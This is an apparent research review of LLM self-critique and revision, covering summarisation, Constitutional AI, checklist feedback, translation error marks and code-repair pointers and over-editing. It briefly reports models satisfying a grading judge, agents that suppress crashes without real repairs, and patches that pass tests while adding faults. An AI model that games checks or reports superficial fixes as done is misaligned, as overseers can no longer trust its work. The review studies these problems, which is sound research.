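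Critiques improved larger models' revisions only when the models wrote several and used the one they rated most helpful. With a single unselected critique, revision did no better than a direct rewrite. The smallest models gained nothing from either method. In these tests, a model could keep its original summary if it rated the revision worse. When the researchers removed that option, small models did exceptionally badly with critiques.

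Writing eight new summaries and keeping the best took about as much computation as writing and ranking several critiques, and worked about as well. Writing eight direct revisions and keeping the best may have worked better, though Saunders and colleagues describe the results as somewhat noisy.

Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) applied critique and revision to harmful answers. The method, developed at Anthropic, started with a model trained only to be helpful, which would comply with harmful requests. In one example, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The model is then asked to identify how its answer is harmful, and it writes that the advice invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. When asked to remove all harmful content, it replaces the answer with a warning against the idea. Pointing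 to the app's name would not have helped, because the fault was in agreeing to the request at all.

Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles, each with its own wording of the critique and revision requests, and drew one at random for each round. They also tried skipping the critique and asking for a revision directly. A separate model, trained on human comparisons of harmful and harmless answers, scored the results. Revisions that followed a critique scored as less harmful for smaller models, but the difference was not noticeable for larger ones. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, but its revisions were generally less harmful than its first answers. They kept the critique step mainly because it might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

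Critiques thus helped the smaller models in *Constitutional AI* and the larger ones in the summarisation study, probably because only the *Constitutional AI* revision requests named the fault. They asked the model to remove harmful content, which a capable model could recognise without a critique. A request to improve a summary does not specify that it should mention a video game, so a good critique added new information, provided that the model could write one and use it.

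Over four rounds of revision, harmlessness scores rose steadily while scores for helpfulness alone fell, a tradeoff that a single score would have hidden.

### Showing the criteria or naming the failures

Lee and colleagues wrote checklists for their 1,000 problems, which allow a direct test of feedback that names requirements. When 34 models revised their answers on their own over five versions, each model's share of answers that met every checklist item changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 percentage points. When GPT-4.1 listed the items that the previous version had failed, that share ended above 90% for most of the commercial models.

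That comparison mixes two kinds of information, because a list of failed items shows the model both which criteria the grader applies and which of them its answer missed. To separate the two, Lee and colleagues added a condition in which two models saw the whole checklist but not which items they had failed.

| Information for the reviser | Llama 3.1 70B: first → second → fifth version | Gemini 2.5 Pro: first → second → fifth version |
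|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% → 4.8% → 4.6% | 29.5% → 30.7% → 31.3% |
| Whole checklist | 4.7% → 45.0% → 48.2% | 29.5% → 70.7% → 75.8% |
| Failed items only | 4.7% → 43.2% → 69.7% | 29.5% → 76.4% → 94.7% |

Giving models the whole checklist, which doesn't identify their failures, produced about 70% of the gain from giving them the list of failures. This suggests that the models mostly lacked knowledge of the criteria and could find many of the failures themselves once they had it. In the first revision, Llama did slightly better with the whole checklist than with its failures named. Lee and colleagues emphasize a different point, concluding from the middle row that models can revise but struggle to identify what needs fixing.

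Naming the failures mattered more in later rounds. The checklist is the same for every version, so only a new list of failures shows a model that it has misjudged an item. By the fifth version, naming the failures added 19 points to Gemini's score and 21 to Llama's. The strongest models in the word-count experiments likewise needed a new count after every attempt.

When the researchers gave models feedback on only half of the checklist, the models fixed the faults identified in it but made much less progress on the rest.

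Small models benefited less even from a full list of failures, and Llama 3.1 8B reached only 30.1%. GPT-5 also scored below most of its competitors, at 79.0%, despite strong first drafts. The 10,000-token limit may have cut some of its answers short. Its first drafts met every item about as often as Gemini's did, but they met only 53.4% of the items on average, compared with Gemini's 72.5%, as would happen if some answers were unfinished.

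The all-or-nothing score can also hide damage done by revision. Over five unaided versions, the share of DeepSeek-R1's answers that met every item fell only from 8.1% to 7.9%, but the average share of items met fell from 44.8% to 34.5%. Its revisions were causing answers that already missed some items to miss more.

These results partly reflect reasoning, since 484 of the 1,000 problems are in mathematics or statistics. Unaided revision did better in law, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points. GPT-4.1 both listed the failures and graded the revisions, so a model could succeed by satisfying that judge. The checklists appear sound, as experts with doctorates judged 96.1% of 854 sampled items appropriate.

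### Marked errors in translation

In translation, a critic can often mark the faulty words. Professional annotators do this using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), highlighting each error and recording its type and severity. *Guiding Large Language Models to Post-Edit Machine Translation with Error Annotations* (Ki and Carpuat, 2024) used these annotations to compare three prompts for improving a translation. A generic prompt asked only for a better version, another added a score out of 100, and a fine-grained one described the error.

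For example, a German translation of "The newer items are bagged only" means that new items come only with luggage. The fine-grained request quotes the faulty German words and labels them a major mistranslation. The reviser therefore gets an error pointer and a partial diagnosis, but has to work out the correction.

The revisers were the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Each language pair had 1,000 test translations, each containing one marked error. With prompting alone, fine-grained feedback had little advantage over the generic request. When the prompt included ten worked examples, most kinds of feedback produced translations of similar quality.

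The researchers also tried marks from xCOMET, an automatic tool for finding translation errors. Out of 200 sampled translations per language pair, these marks matched the human ones in only 24 to 42. Llama 2 still revised about as well with them as with the human marks when it had ten examples. If the models had relied on the marked locations, such different marks should have produced different results.

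This changed when Ki and Carpuat trained Llama 2 on 16,000 to 26,000 annotated translations per language pair, either with the marks in the request or with the generic request. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results on COMET, an automatic measure that compares a translation with a human one.

| Version | Chinese to English | English to German | English to Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
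| Original translation | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Revised by prompting, ten examples | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Revised after training, generic request | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Revised after training, marked errors | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Training with marked errors beat training with the generic request by 0.04 to 0.06. Part of that gap reflects a weak baseline, because for German and Russian the model trained with the generic request did worse than an untrained model given ten examples. Training with marked errors clearly beat the untrained model only in Chinese-to-English translation.

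Bilingual raters mostly agreed that the trained models had resolved the marked errors and improved the translations, although about 40 of the 150 ratings for Russian leaned towards disagreement. The models also rewrote unmarked text to sound more natural. Some raters liked these changes, but they sometimes lost nuance. When the researchers asked untrained models to improve 200 error-free translations, the automatic scores dropped slightly. Fine-grained feedback was among the conditions that caused the fewest needless changes.

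Even in translation, error locations are less certain than in arithmetic. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) measured the overlap between different annotators' marks with an F1 score, where 1 means identical marks and 0 means no overlap. Agreement between rounds of human annotation reached 0.51 at most, and agreement between humans and four language models ranged from 0.39 to 0.44. Much of the disagreement came from minor errors in long, nearly perfect translations. An experiment that uses one annotator's marks as oracle locations therefore partly tests whether the reviser shares that annotator's preferences.

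Some newer translation systems include error marking. *Diagnose, Then Repair* (2026) uses it for specialist texts, where one stage labels errors and another edits the translation. In *North Small Translate*, Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) describe a Cohere translation model that learned to revise both with and without marked errors. They first tried to teach it to find errors using human marks, but it did barely better than the untrained model. They suspected that the human marks were inconsistent and switched to marks made by a strong language model.

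### Turning revisions into training data

Revisions can also teach a model to write better first drafts, which was their purpose in *Constitutional AI*. Bai and colleagues collected four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts, discarded the drafts and critiques, and trained a model to answer each prompt with the revised text. They mixed in ordinary helpful answers to keep the model from becoming less useful. They tested the critique step by comparing the revisions themselves, not models trained on them, so the test doesn't show whether critiques lead to better training data.

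Another approach keeps the draft. Preference training takes two answers to the same request and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one, and a revision and its draft form a ready-made pair. Kocmi and colleagues build such pairs in a loop:

1. The model being trained translates a text.
2. A judge model marks the errors, and the program drops the text if there are none.
3. A third model corrects the marked errors.
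4. The judge checks the result, and the cycle repeats until no major error remains or it has run ten times.

The training stage that used these pairs raised an automatic quality score from 76.2% to 80.1%. This gain reflects the whole stage, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the marks.

A training pair gives the clearest signal when its two texts differ in one respect. For conversations about emotional support, *StageWell* (2026) has a model improve a reply on a single named quality while keeping its meaning and its role in the conversation. If the model could improve everything at once, training might reward length or extra detail along with the intended change. Naming one quality limits the revision much as an error pointer would, even though the fault has no specific location in the reply.

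CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, studied how to use localized human criticism. Annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked in 277 long answers by Llama 3.1 8B and chose reasons from a list. The model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. This produced 1,303 incremental improvements, which the researchers used to build several kinds of training pair.

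People compared the trained models' answers on 40 new prompts. The table gives the results as Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead normally means winning about 64% of comparisons.

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 1383 |
| Two independent answers, ranked by a person | 277 | 1465 |
| Draft and version with one passage revised | 277 | 1525 |
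| Draft and fully revised version | 277 | 1612 |
| Each version and the next, reduced sample | 277 | 1620 |
| Each version and the next, all pairs | 1,303 | 1634 |

Revised answers made better training data than ranked ones, although the 95% interval for the gap between the best method and ordinary ranking runs from 4 to 247 points. Splitting the revision into small steps produced no statistically detectable improvement. Marking and explaining passages took annotators only 9% longer than ranking two answers.

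But every revision came from criticism that was both localized and explained. The study compared ways to divide a revision into training pairs and included no revisions made from a holistic critique. CH-Wang and colleagues ask what would happen if annotators marked passages without giving reasons, so that the model had to guess the fault, but they did not test this pure form of error pointer. The annotators agreed moderately on which of two answers was better but hardly at all on which exact passages to mark, though the researchers point out that people who mark different passages may still accept each other's criticisms.

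Other recent training methods use criticism without testing whether its form matters. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trains Qwen3-8B to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 reasoning freely about each story's merits before scoring it. In *FBOS-RL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a checking program identifies the flaws in a travel plan, such as a broken constraint, and the model revises the plan. Training then makes the model more likely to produce successful revisions as first answers, and separately rewards it for revising well. With the same number of attempts, Qwen3-14B produced valid plans in 87.4% of cases, compared with 84.2% after standard reinforcement learning. None of the comparison runs had the model revise after receiving only a verdict, without the flaws named, so the gain may come as much from the second attempt as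 from the named flaws.

A critic can also be trained to write critiques that lead to better revisions. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) did this and compared the result with a critic trained on another model's preferences between critiques. Human evaluators found that the critic trained for better revisions offered concrete steps that the reviser could easily follow. The other critic often analysed faults more thoroughly but made vaguer suggestions, and it sometimes criticised the wrong thing. This suggests that the critiques a judge prefers are not always the ones that help a reviser.

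*Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) varied only the critique, though it used reasoning problems rather than prose. Its three training sets contained the same faulty answers and the same corrected ones. In the first set, the critique identified the exact error. In the second, it was a detailed critique of an unrelated problem, and in the third it was always the same sentence, which said that the answer was incorrect and asked for a new one. On the GSM8K word problems, models trained on the three sets scored 85.5%, 85.6% and 85.7% respectively. The model had scored 85.3% before training, so these problems left almost no room to detect a benefit from a good critique.

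## Pointing to faulty lines in code repair

Revising code avoids some of the difficulties of revising prose. A test runs a program on an input and compares the result with the expected one, so whether the program passes doesn't depend on anyone's taste. A failed test also identifies an input on which the program crashes or gives a wrong output. A critic can usually point to the lines that need to change, unless the fault is missing code.

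If the tests are correct, a failed test proves the program is wrong, but a program can pass a handful of tests and still fail on other inputs. Researchers therefore often give the reviser a few public tests and grade the final program on hidden ones. Criticism without any tests is even riskier, as the broken programs in Chen's experiments with Verbal Process Supervision showed.

### Where a program fails and where its fault lies

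This Python function should return the average of the positive readings in a list:

```
1  def average_positive(readings):
2      kept = []
3      for r in readings:
4          if r > 10:
5              kept.append(r)
6      return sum(kept) / len(kept)
```

The fault is in line 4, where the 10 should be 0. Given the readings 4 and 8, the function discards both, and Python stops at line 6 because it can't divide by zero. The error message points to line 6, although nothing in that line needs to change. A reviser that took the message as an error pointer might add a check that returns 0 when the list is empty. This would prevent the crash, but the function would return 0 instead of 6. Given the readings 4 and 20, the function returns 20 instead of 12 without crashing, so there is no error message to give a line number.

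Failures without a useful error message are common in real projects. *ORACLE-SWE* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,032 tasks from Python projects, most of them bug fixes. The failing test produced an error inside the project's own code in only 281 of the tasks (27%). The others typically involved a fault in the program's logic, such as a calculation that gives a wrong result.

Removing the symptom is also much easier than making the right repair. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) tested a Gemini 3 Pro agent on Linux kernel crashes. When the agent was free to search the code, it stopped 75.0% of the crashes, but only 15.3% of its patches were equivalent to the developers' own. When the researchers told it which files the developers had changed, it stopped 69.4% of the crashes, and 17.2% of its patches were equivalent. The researchers interpret this as less suppression of crashes. However,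 the gain in equivalent patches is only about 2 percentage points, and a patch can differ from the developers' and still be right.

### From fault localization to self-repair

Programmers automated parts of fault localization, the search for faulty code, long before language models. As Sepidband, Pham and Hemmati (2026) explain in *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*, the classic method ranks parts of a program by how often failing and passing tests run them. Early repair systems needed such a ranking because the number of possible edits to a large program is enormous. The ranking is often imprecise. In the function above, every test with at least one reading runs line 4, whether it passes or fails, so the ranking can't separate the faulty line from lines 2, 3 and 6.

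Language models can rewrite a whole program without a separate search for the fault. Self-Debugging, which Chen, Lin and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not require anything to identify a faulty line. The model explains its program and then revises it using the explanation and the test results.

Olausson and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared having a model revise its own code with using the same amount of computation to generate fresh programs. They found that the gains from revision were often modest and sometimes absent. The gains grew when a stronger model wrote the feedback, and GPT-4 repaired more programs with feedback from people than with its own. They concluded that the models' ability to explain what was wrong with their code limited how well they could repair it.

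Two studies disagree on whether feedback should include a bug's location. *MdEval* (2024) found that giving models the location significantly raised the share of bugs they repaired on the first attempt, and that locating bugs was harder for models than repairing them. *Aligning the Objective of LLM-based Program Repair* (2024) instead let models refine the whole program without first identifying the faulty statements. Its method correctly repaired 180 bugs in Defects4J, a standard collection of Java bugs, 10% more than the best earlier methods did when given the exact location.

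That comparison changed both whether the model was given the fault's location and the form of its answer, so it doesn't show that locations are useless. The earlier methods removed the faulty lines and had the model fill the gap, while the new one had it write a complete program, which is closer to how such models learn to write.

### How FLARE chooses a line

Yao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, provide a more direct test of error pointers for code. Their method uses the fact that models tend to assign lower probabilities to the tokens they write when the code is faulty. It works as follows:

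1. The model writes a program, and FLARE records the probability of each token.
2. FLARE combines tokens that belong to one name or symbol. The variable name "max_retries", for example, may consist of three tokens. If their probabilities are 0.9, 0.99 and 0.8, the probability of the whole name is their product, about 0.71.
3. A small neural network reads the program, including the type and probability of each name or symbol, and scores how likely each is to be the first error. The researchers trained it on 10,504 faulty programs by 11 language models, with the first wrong token labelled.
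4. Each line receives the highest score of anything in it. Averaging the scores instead lowered the final success rate on one benchmark from 65.1% to 59.4%, probably because one wrong symbol can be lost among many correct ones.
5. The model receives the task, its program, the result of a failed test and the most suspicious line, with a note that this line may be relevant. It then writes a complete new program.
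6. FLARE runs the public tests again and repeats the process until the program passes or has gone through five rounds.

The message about the line contains no diagnosis or remedy, so it is an error pointer in the strict sense, although the location is a guess. To check the guesses, one researcher marked the first faulty line in 100 failed programs. The network ranked that line first in 67 programs and in its top ten in 89. A language model asked to list suspicious lines ranked it first in 51 and in its top ten in 79. FLARE needs token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

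Yao and colleagues removed the pointer and the test results in turn from GPT-4o-mini's prompt to measure how much each helped. They used LiveCodeBench, which has programming contest problems, and BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks that use many software libraries. The table gives the share of tasks solved when the model wrote one or ten revisions per round.

| Information in the prompt | LiveCodeBench: one / ten | BigCodeBench: one / ten |
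|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 50.29% / 58.29% | 53.77% / 59.47% |
| Suspicious line only | 50.86% / 55.43% | 50.35% / 58.42% |
| Both | 54.86% / 65.14% | 58.51% / 69.65% |

With one revision per round, giving the model both the test results and the suspicious line worked better than giving it either alone. On LiveCodeBench, which has 175 tasks, the first drafts solved 77. Revision raised this to 88 with test results alone, 89 with the line alone, and 96 with both, but a difference of seven or eight tasks could be due to chance. The evidence is much stronger on BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 tasks. The combination solved 54 more of them than test results alone and 93 more than the line alone.

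In all three conditions, the prompt also told the model that its program had failed. No condition gave this verdict alone, so the experiment compares what a symptom and a pointer add to it but does not measure the full value of either.

### Ten guesses instead of one

If the top-ranked line is the wrong one, a single revision may waste the round. To reduce this risk, FLARE's larger version writes ten prompts, one naming each of the ten most suspicious lines. It runs the ten resulting programs on the public tests and uses the best one in the next round. For GPT-4o-mini, this raised the success rate by 10.3 points on LiveCodeBench and 11.1 on BigCodeBench.

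Much of that gain comes from having more tries. With test results and no pointer, going from one revision to ten added 8.0 points on LiveCodeBench and 5.7 on BigCodeBench. But the advantage of including a suspicious line also grew, from 4.6 to 6.9 points on LiveCodeBench and from 4.7 to 10.2 on BigCodeBench. We would expect this if later guesses make up for a wrong first one. In 22 of the 100 labelled programs, the faulty line was among the top ten guesses but not first.

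Another possible explanation is that ten prompts about different lines produce more varied programs than ten prompts with the same content. Pointing to ten random lines would have distinguished between the two explanations, much as random restart points did in Tyen and colleagues' backtracking experiment, but Yao and colleagues didn't include that comparison.

They compared revision with fresh attempts to address a question like Olausson's. GPT-4o-mini wrote ten independent programs for each task, and the one that passed the most public tests became its answer. This solved 63.4% of LiveCodeBench and 62.0% of BigCodeBench, more than revision guided by test results alone, which allowed ten revisions per round for up to five rounds. Revision outperformed fresh attempts only when the model was also given the suspicious lines.

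On LiveCodeBench, the two approaches used similar numbers of tokens, averaging 28,400 per task for FLARE and 25,500 for the fresh attempts, but FLARE solved only three more tasks. Results varied among other models. GLM-5.1 solved 86.9% of LiveCodeBench with FLARE and 77.7% with fresh attempts, while the small Qwen3-8B did slightly better with fresh attempts, at 49.1% against 46.9%.

Better pointers would not have solved most of the remaining problems. One of the researchers read 418 final programs that were still wrong and attributed 253 of the failures to reasoning the model couldn't do, even when the pointer was useful. In another 88, the model had misunderstood the task, and 77 involved long chains of changing values in which fixing one step often broke a later one.

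A pointer can sometimes help even when the whole approach is wrong. One task asked for a selection of foods that stays within a calorie limit and makes the smallest of three vitamin totals as large as possible. The first program optimised each vitamin separately, so it could use the full calorie allowance for each of three different selections. FLARE pointed to the line that set up the separate tables, and the model switched to a method that looked for a single selection. Self-Debugging and two other revision methods kept optimising the vitamins separately. This is one example chosen by the researchers, but it shows that the right line to point to may be where a mistaken idea first appears, even if the repair changes much more of the program.

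### When the location is correct

FLARE guesses where a bug is. To get an oracle location instead, researchers usually compare the faulty program with a human-corrected version and take the lines that changed. A bug can often be fixed in more than one place, so these lines may not be the only location for a good repair.

Pointers to faulty lines help a great deal in short programs. In *Rethinking Automated Program Repair*, Liu, Bigdeli and colleagues (2026) collected 640 faulty programs that needed only small changes from AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest site. They gave DeepSeek-V3.2 the problem, the program, the error message and up to three failed tests, and allowed it up to ten attempts without extended reasoning. They used two repair systems, ChatRepair, which revises in a dialogue using feedback on earlier attempts, and CodeCorrector, which first analyses the program to work out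 the direction of the repair.

With the faulty lines marked, the two systems repaired 292 and 295 programs. Without the marks, ChatRepair still repaired 205, but CodeCorrector repaired only 112. How much a pointer helps therefore depends heavily on how well the rest of the system works without one.

Vaguer pointers gave mixed results. When Liu and colleagues marked a block of code around the change instead of the exact lines, ChatRepair repaired 237 programs and CodeCorrector repaired 179. Marking the block helped ChatRepair only over later attempts. On its first attempt, ChatRepair repaired 93 programs with the block marked, compared with 128 with no location given and 194 with the exact lines marked.

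Liu and colleagues conclude that exact locations matter less as bugs become more complex, but their results don't consistently follow that pattern. Removing the location cut the odds of repair to 0.32 times their previous level for single-line bugs, 0.31 times for bugs that required single-line changes in several places, and 0.45 times for bugs that affected several places and required changes to more than one line in at least one of them.

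Results are less uniform for larger projects. Many studies use SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks in which models try to resolve issues reported by users of real software projects and hidden tests check the result. *Beyond Localization* (2026) gave three repair systems the true location for 300 such issues. All three resolved more issues, but each still resolved less than 50%, and some issues that a system had resolved on its own were no longer resolved. Li and colleagues gave the true files, functions and lines to an agent that could explore the project and run tests, and its success rate on bug fixes rose by 13.9 percentage points.

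Sepidband and colleagues found that listing the faulty lines gave almost no benefit once the model had the right file. They gave GPT-5-mini one attempt at each of 500 issues, with no tools. It resolved 18 from the issue description alone, 281 with the full text of the files that needed changing, and 282 with the faulty lines listed as well. They repeated the comparison with 12 different selections of files and functions. On average, adding the faulty lines lowered the number of resolved issues by 0.8, with results ranging from 12 fewer to 9 more. Each condition ran only once, so differences of that size may be chance.

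| Task and system | Location supplied | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest programs, ChatRepair | Lines | 32.0% | 45.6% |
| Contest programs, CodeCorrector | Lines | 17.5% | 46.1% |
| SWE-bench Lite, Agentless | Fault location | 28.0% | 40.3% |
| SWE-bench Lite, KGCompass | Fault location | 29.3% | 43.0% |
| SWE-bench Lite, ExpeRepair | Fault location | 32.7% | 39.0% |
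| Bug fixes in three benchmarks, SWE-agent | Files, functions and lines | 23.2% | 37.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5-mini with the right files | Lines | 56.2% | 56.4% |

The last row differs from the others partly because its starting point already includes the right files. In the four rows above it, the system had to find the files itself, so the true location could save it from editing the wrong part of the project. According to Li and colleagues, agents asked to report where a change was needed identified 74.9% of the right files but only 48.2% of the right lines. Much of the benefit of providing the true location in a large project may therefore come from identifying the file.

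That doesn't explain why exact lines helped so much in the contest programs, where there was no file to find. One possible reason is that Liu and colleagues marked the lines in the program itself, while Sepidband and colleagues listed line numbers separately from the code, which leaves the model to match the numbers to the text. The contest prompts also included failed tests, while GPT-5-mini had only the user's description of the problem, and knowing where to edit is of limited use when the model doesn't know exactly what the code should do.

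### What a failing test adds to a pointer

Li and colleagues tested several kinds of information on the same tasks. On bug fixes, details of the functions that call the faulty code or run after it raised the agent's success rate to 39.8%, slightly more than the bug's true location did. A test that reproduced the bug raised it to 67.3%. *Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that the exact faulty lines improved repair, but that errors from failed tests improved it more for almost all combinations of model and programming language it covered.

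The comparison favours the test because it was one of the hidden tests used for grading. It therefore showed the agent exactly what a successful repair had to do, which a user's report often leaves vague. Li and colleagues looked for patches that merely satisfied the test and found none. When they replaced the test with a description of the required behaviour, without any code, the benefit fell by only about 4 points, so most of the benefit evidently came from knowing the requirement. Similarly, models in Lee and colleagues' checklist experiment improved greatly once they knew the grading criteria.

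Tests still helped more than locations when another model had to supply both. GPT-5 studied 100 of the issues and passed its findings to the weaker GPT-4o. GPT-5's tests raised GPT-4o's success rate by 26 points, compared with 12 points for its locations.

Locations and tests also work well together. On one set of Python tasks, Li and colleagues found that GPT-5 succeeded in 80.0% of cases when given both the reproducing test and the true location. It succeeded in 56.8% with the test and checks that existing features still worked, and in 29.1% with the location and those checks. As in FLARE, the agent did best when it had both a clear symptom and a place to look for the cause.

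The wording of the symptom also matters. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PGS*, compared two descriptions of the same failed test. The ordinary description gave the input, expected output and actual output. The other presented the failure as a violation of a general rule. For the averaging function, the ordinary description would be that readings of 4 and 20 should give 12 but gave 20. The rule might be that the average of two different positive numbers must be lower than the larger one.

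On hard LiveCodeBench problems, 28.1% of programs were correct before revision. One revision raised this to 32.0% with the ordinary message and to 36.2% with a message stating the broken rule. Neither message identifies a line. The rule is closer to a pointer to an unmet requirement. He and colleagues suggest that it encourages a general repair, whereas a single example can lead the model to patch the program for that one input.

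These rules are useful only if they are true, and they may not be, because a language model writes them. He et al. found that checking a solution was easier for a model than writing one. On 100 problems, a version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote correct programs for 63% but verified solutions with 87% accuracy. Discarding rules that contradicted the public tests raised verification accuracy to 93%.

They also found that shorter failing inputs made better feedback. Averaged over three models, feedback based on the shortest input improved success on easy LiveCodeBench problems by 13.2 points, compared with 9.1 for the longest. On hard problems, the gains were 4.0 and 2.2 points. With a short input, the model has fewer steps to trace between the start of the program and the failure.

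Simplifying feedback can also remove the information needed to find the fault. In *MoMHa*, Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026) had a coding agent repeatedly improve a program that uses a language model to sort texts into categories. The agent's best program reached 41.0% accuracy when the agent saw only the scores of earlier versions, 34.9% when it saw scores and written summaries, and 57.0% when it saw full records of what each version had done. Mukherjee and Tanjim suggest that the summaries hid which call to the language model had caused a failure, while the full records let the agent trace it.

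The evidence that summaries do harm is weak. *Meta-Harness* (2026), an earlier study with the same three kinds of feedback, reports both the best and the median program. Adding summaries to the scores lowered the best result from 41.3% to 38.7% but barely changed the median (34.6% to 34.9%). Mukherjee and Tanjim report 34.9% as a best result, which is identical to that median, but their other two figures are close to the earlier study's best results. Their three numbers may therefore not be comparable.

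Full records did clearly better in both studies. In *Meta-Harness*, the best result with full records was 56.7% and the median was 50.0%. But both comparisons used text classification, and the advantage doesn't seem to extend to every kind of program. Mukherjee and Tanjim compared full records with scores alone across seven kinds of task, including mathematics and programming, and found an average accuracy of 53.9% with either.

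## Rewriting more than the error requires

Most of the repair rates in the previous section count a one-line change and a complete rewrite equally if both pass the tests. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, measure over-editing by comparing each working repair with the minimal fix. Researchers usually establish the minimal fix by planting a fault in a correct program, so that undoing their change is the smallest repair. As a result, the model is usually repairing code it didn't write.

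### Measuring the excess

The averaging function from the previous section makes a convenient example. Its only fault is that line 4 keeps readings above 10 instead of above 0, so the minimal fix changes one number. Suppose a model returns this version instead:

```
def average_positive(readings):
    if not readings:                          # new
        return 0                              # new
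    kept = []
    for r in readings:
        if r > 0:                             # changed (the fix)
            kept.append(r)
    if not kept:                              # new
        return 0                              # new
    return round(sum(kept) / len(kept), 2)    # changed
```

Six lines differ from the faulty program, and only one of them had to.

Zhu and colleagues measure the size of an edit by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements of tokens that turn one program into the other. Here a token is a Python name, number or symbol. They compare only the bodies of the functions and divide the count by the number of tokens in the longer one, which gives a distance *d* between 0 and 1. Then

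excess edit distance = *d*(model's repair, faulty program) − *d*(minimal fix, faulty program)

The body of the faulty function has 30 tokens. The minimal fix replaces one of them, so its distance is 1/30, or 0.03. The rewrite has 47 tokens and takes 17 insertions and one replacement, so its distance is 18/47, or 0.38, and its excess is 0.35.

A second measure is the share of edited lines that were necessary, which *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) calls precision. The rewrite's precision is one in six, or 17%. The benchmark's own scoring also credits a few extra lines per bug if the model's repair depends on them. But it applies each block of changes separately and credits a block only if it fixes a bug without the others. A correct rewrite that replaced the list with a running total could therefore score zero, because the lines that update the total fail without the line that creates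 it.

Zhu and colleagues also measure added complexity, using a score that rises with every branch and loop, and rises more when they are nested. The score detects short patches that make a program harder to follow.

| Measure | One-line fix | Six-line rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Excess edit distance | 0 | 0.35 |
| Edited lines that were necessary | 100% | 17% |
| Added complexity | 0 | 2 |

Edit distance matches programmers' judgments of patches well. Three developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which models had written them. When a majority preferred one patch, it had the smaller excess edit distance in 94.8% of cases for ease of review and 96.9% for faithfulness to the original. Added complexity matched their choices only about 70% of the time.

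### Why passing the tests is not enough

The rewritten function correctly returns 12 for readings of 4 and 20. A reviewer still has to read six changed lines, decide whether an empty list should give 0, and find out whether anything else in the program needs unrounded averages. The rounding has also introduced a fault, because readings of 0.001 and 0.002 now average to zero. Tests that use only larger numbers would miss it.

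In real projects, too, models rewrite more than the error requires. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (Ho, Le-Cong et al., 2025) tested language models on 200 regression bugs, faults that appear when a change breaks something that used to work. One faulty function, which decoded messages from a device, needed a single check that at least two bytes remained before it read a status value. GPT-4o added six checks around four different reads.

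Three of the extra checks were merely unnecessary, but another caused a new error. If only two or three bytes remained where the four-byte time should be, the check made the function skip the time without moving past those bytes. The function then read part of the time as the status and produced a wrong position record. No test covered a message cut off at that point, so the patch passed.

Ho and colleagues classed 7 of 59 sampled failures as over-repair of this kind. A model can also delete too much. In another of their cases, the bug affected two places, and GPT-4o corrected one but deleted the whole block of code containing the other. That block runs only when a certain file exists, and the tests never created the file.

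*Precise Debugging Benchmark* reports that 39.2% of the failing patches its researchers inspected had fixed every planted bug but broken something else. The researchers also took 216 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests and submitted them to an online judge with a larger hidden test set, which rejected only four. Those four had an average precision of 0.25, compared with 0.45 for the accepted patches. This fits the idea that heavy rewriting hides faults, but four cases can't establish it.

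A larger edit is sometimes justified. One of Zhu and colleagues' annotators examined 100 working repairs with a high excess and found that 79 contained needless edits, 17 were valid fixes that differed from the planted one, and 4 were unclear. The measures can also penalise useful extra edits. In about 2% of the over-sized patches that the *Precise Debugging Benchmark* researchers inspected, the extra edits fixed real bugs that the reference solution had missed.

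All three measures depend on the assumption that the rest of the draft is worth keeping. That assumption fails when the whole approach is wrong, as in the food-selection task that FLARE solved by switching to a different method, or when the user has asked for a redesign or a new feature.

### How much models over-edit

Zhu and colleagues planted one or two small faults in each of 400 Python functions from BigCodeBench. A program made the changes using a fixed list, which included turning "less than" into "less than or equal to" and shifting a list position by one. The functions averaged about ten lines, and half of the faults could each be fixed by changing one token.

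One example is an off-by-one error with a one-line fix. GPT-5.4 removed five lines and added 60, including input checks, data type conversions and a procedure for resampling a curve. The one-line fix and GPT-5.4's version passed the same five tests. Some other models added only about two lines when repairing this function, so the task did not require a long patch.

The researchers then appended a short clause to the request, asking the model to "keep as much of the original code as possible". They tried it with 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting. On average:

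- excess edit distance fell from 0.195 to 0.131
- added complexity fell by 26.6%
- the share of functions repaired rose by 2.3 percentage points

The clause reduced the excess in all 50 combinations and raised the repair rate in 40. The excess fell most for the models that rewrote most. GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting went from 0.299 to 0.159, while Claude Opus 4.7, which already made small edits, barely changed. Evidently much of the excess comes from how models interpret a request to fix something, rather than an inability to make a small repair. But about two-thirds of the average excess remained.

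Neither more reasoning nor a larger model reliably prevented over-editing. Reasoning reduced it in some models and increased it in others. In one family of open coding models, excess distance rose from 0.108 in the 14-billion-parameter version to 0.127 in the 32-billion-parameter version.

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* uses language models to plant faults, so the faults are less mechanical. Its main set has 5,751 programs, each with one to four faulty lines. A harder set has faults that span several lines, some of them in files from real projects. Every model tested was told to make minimal edits.

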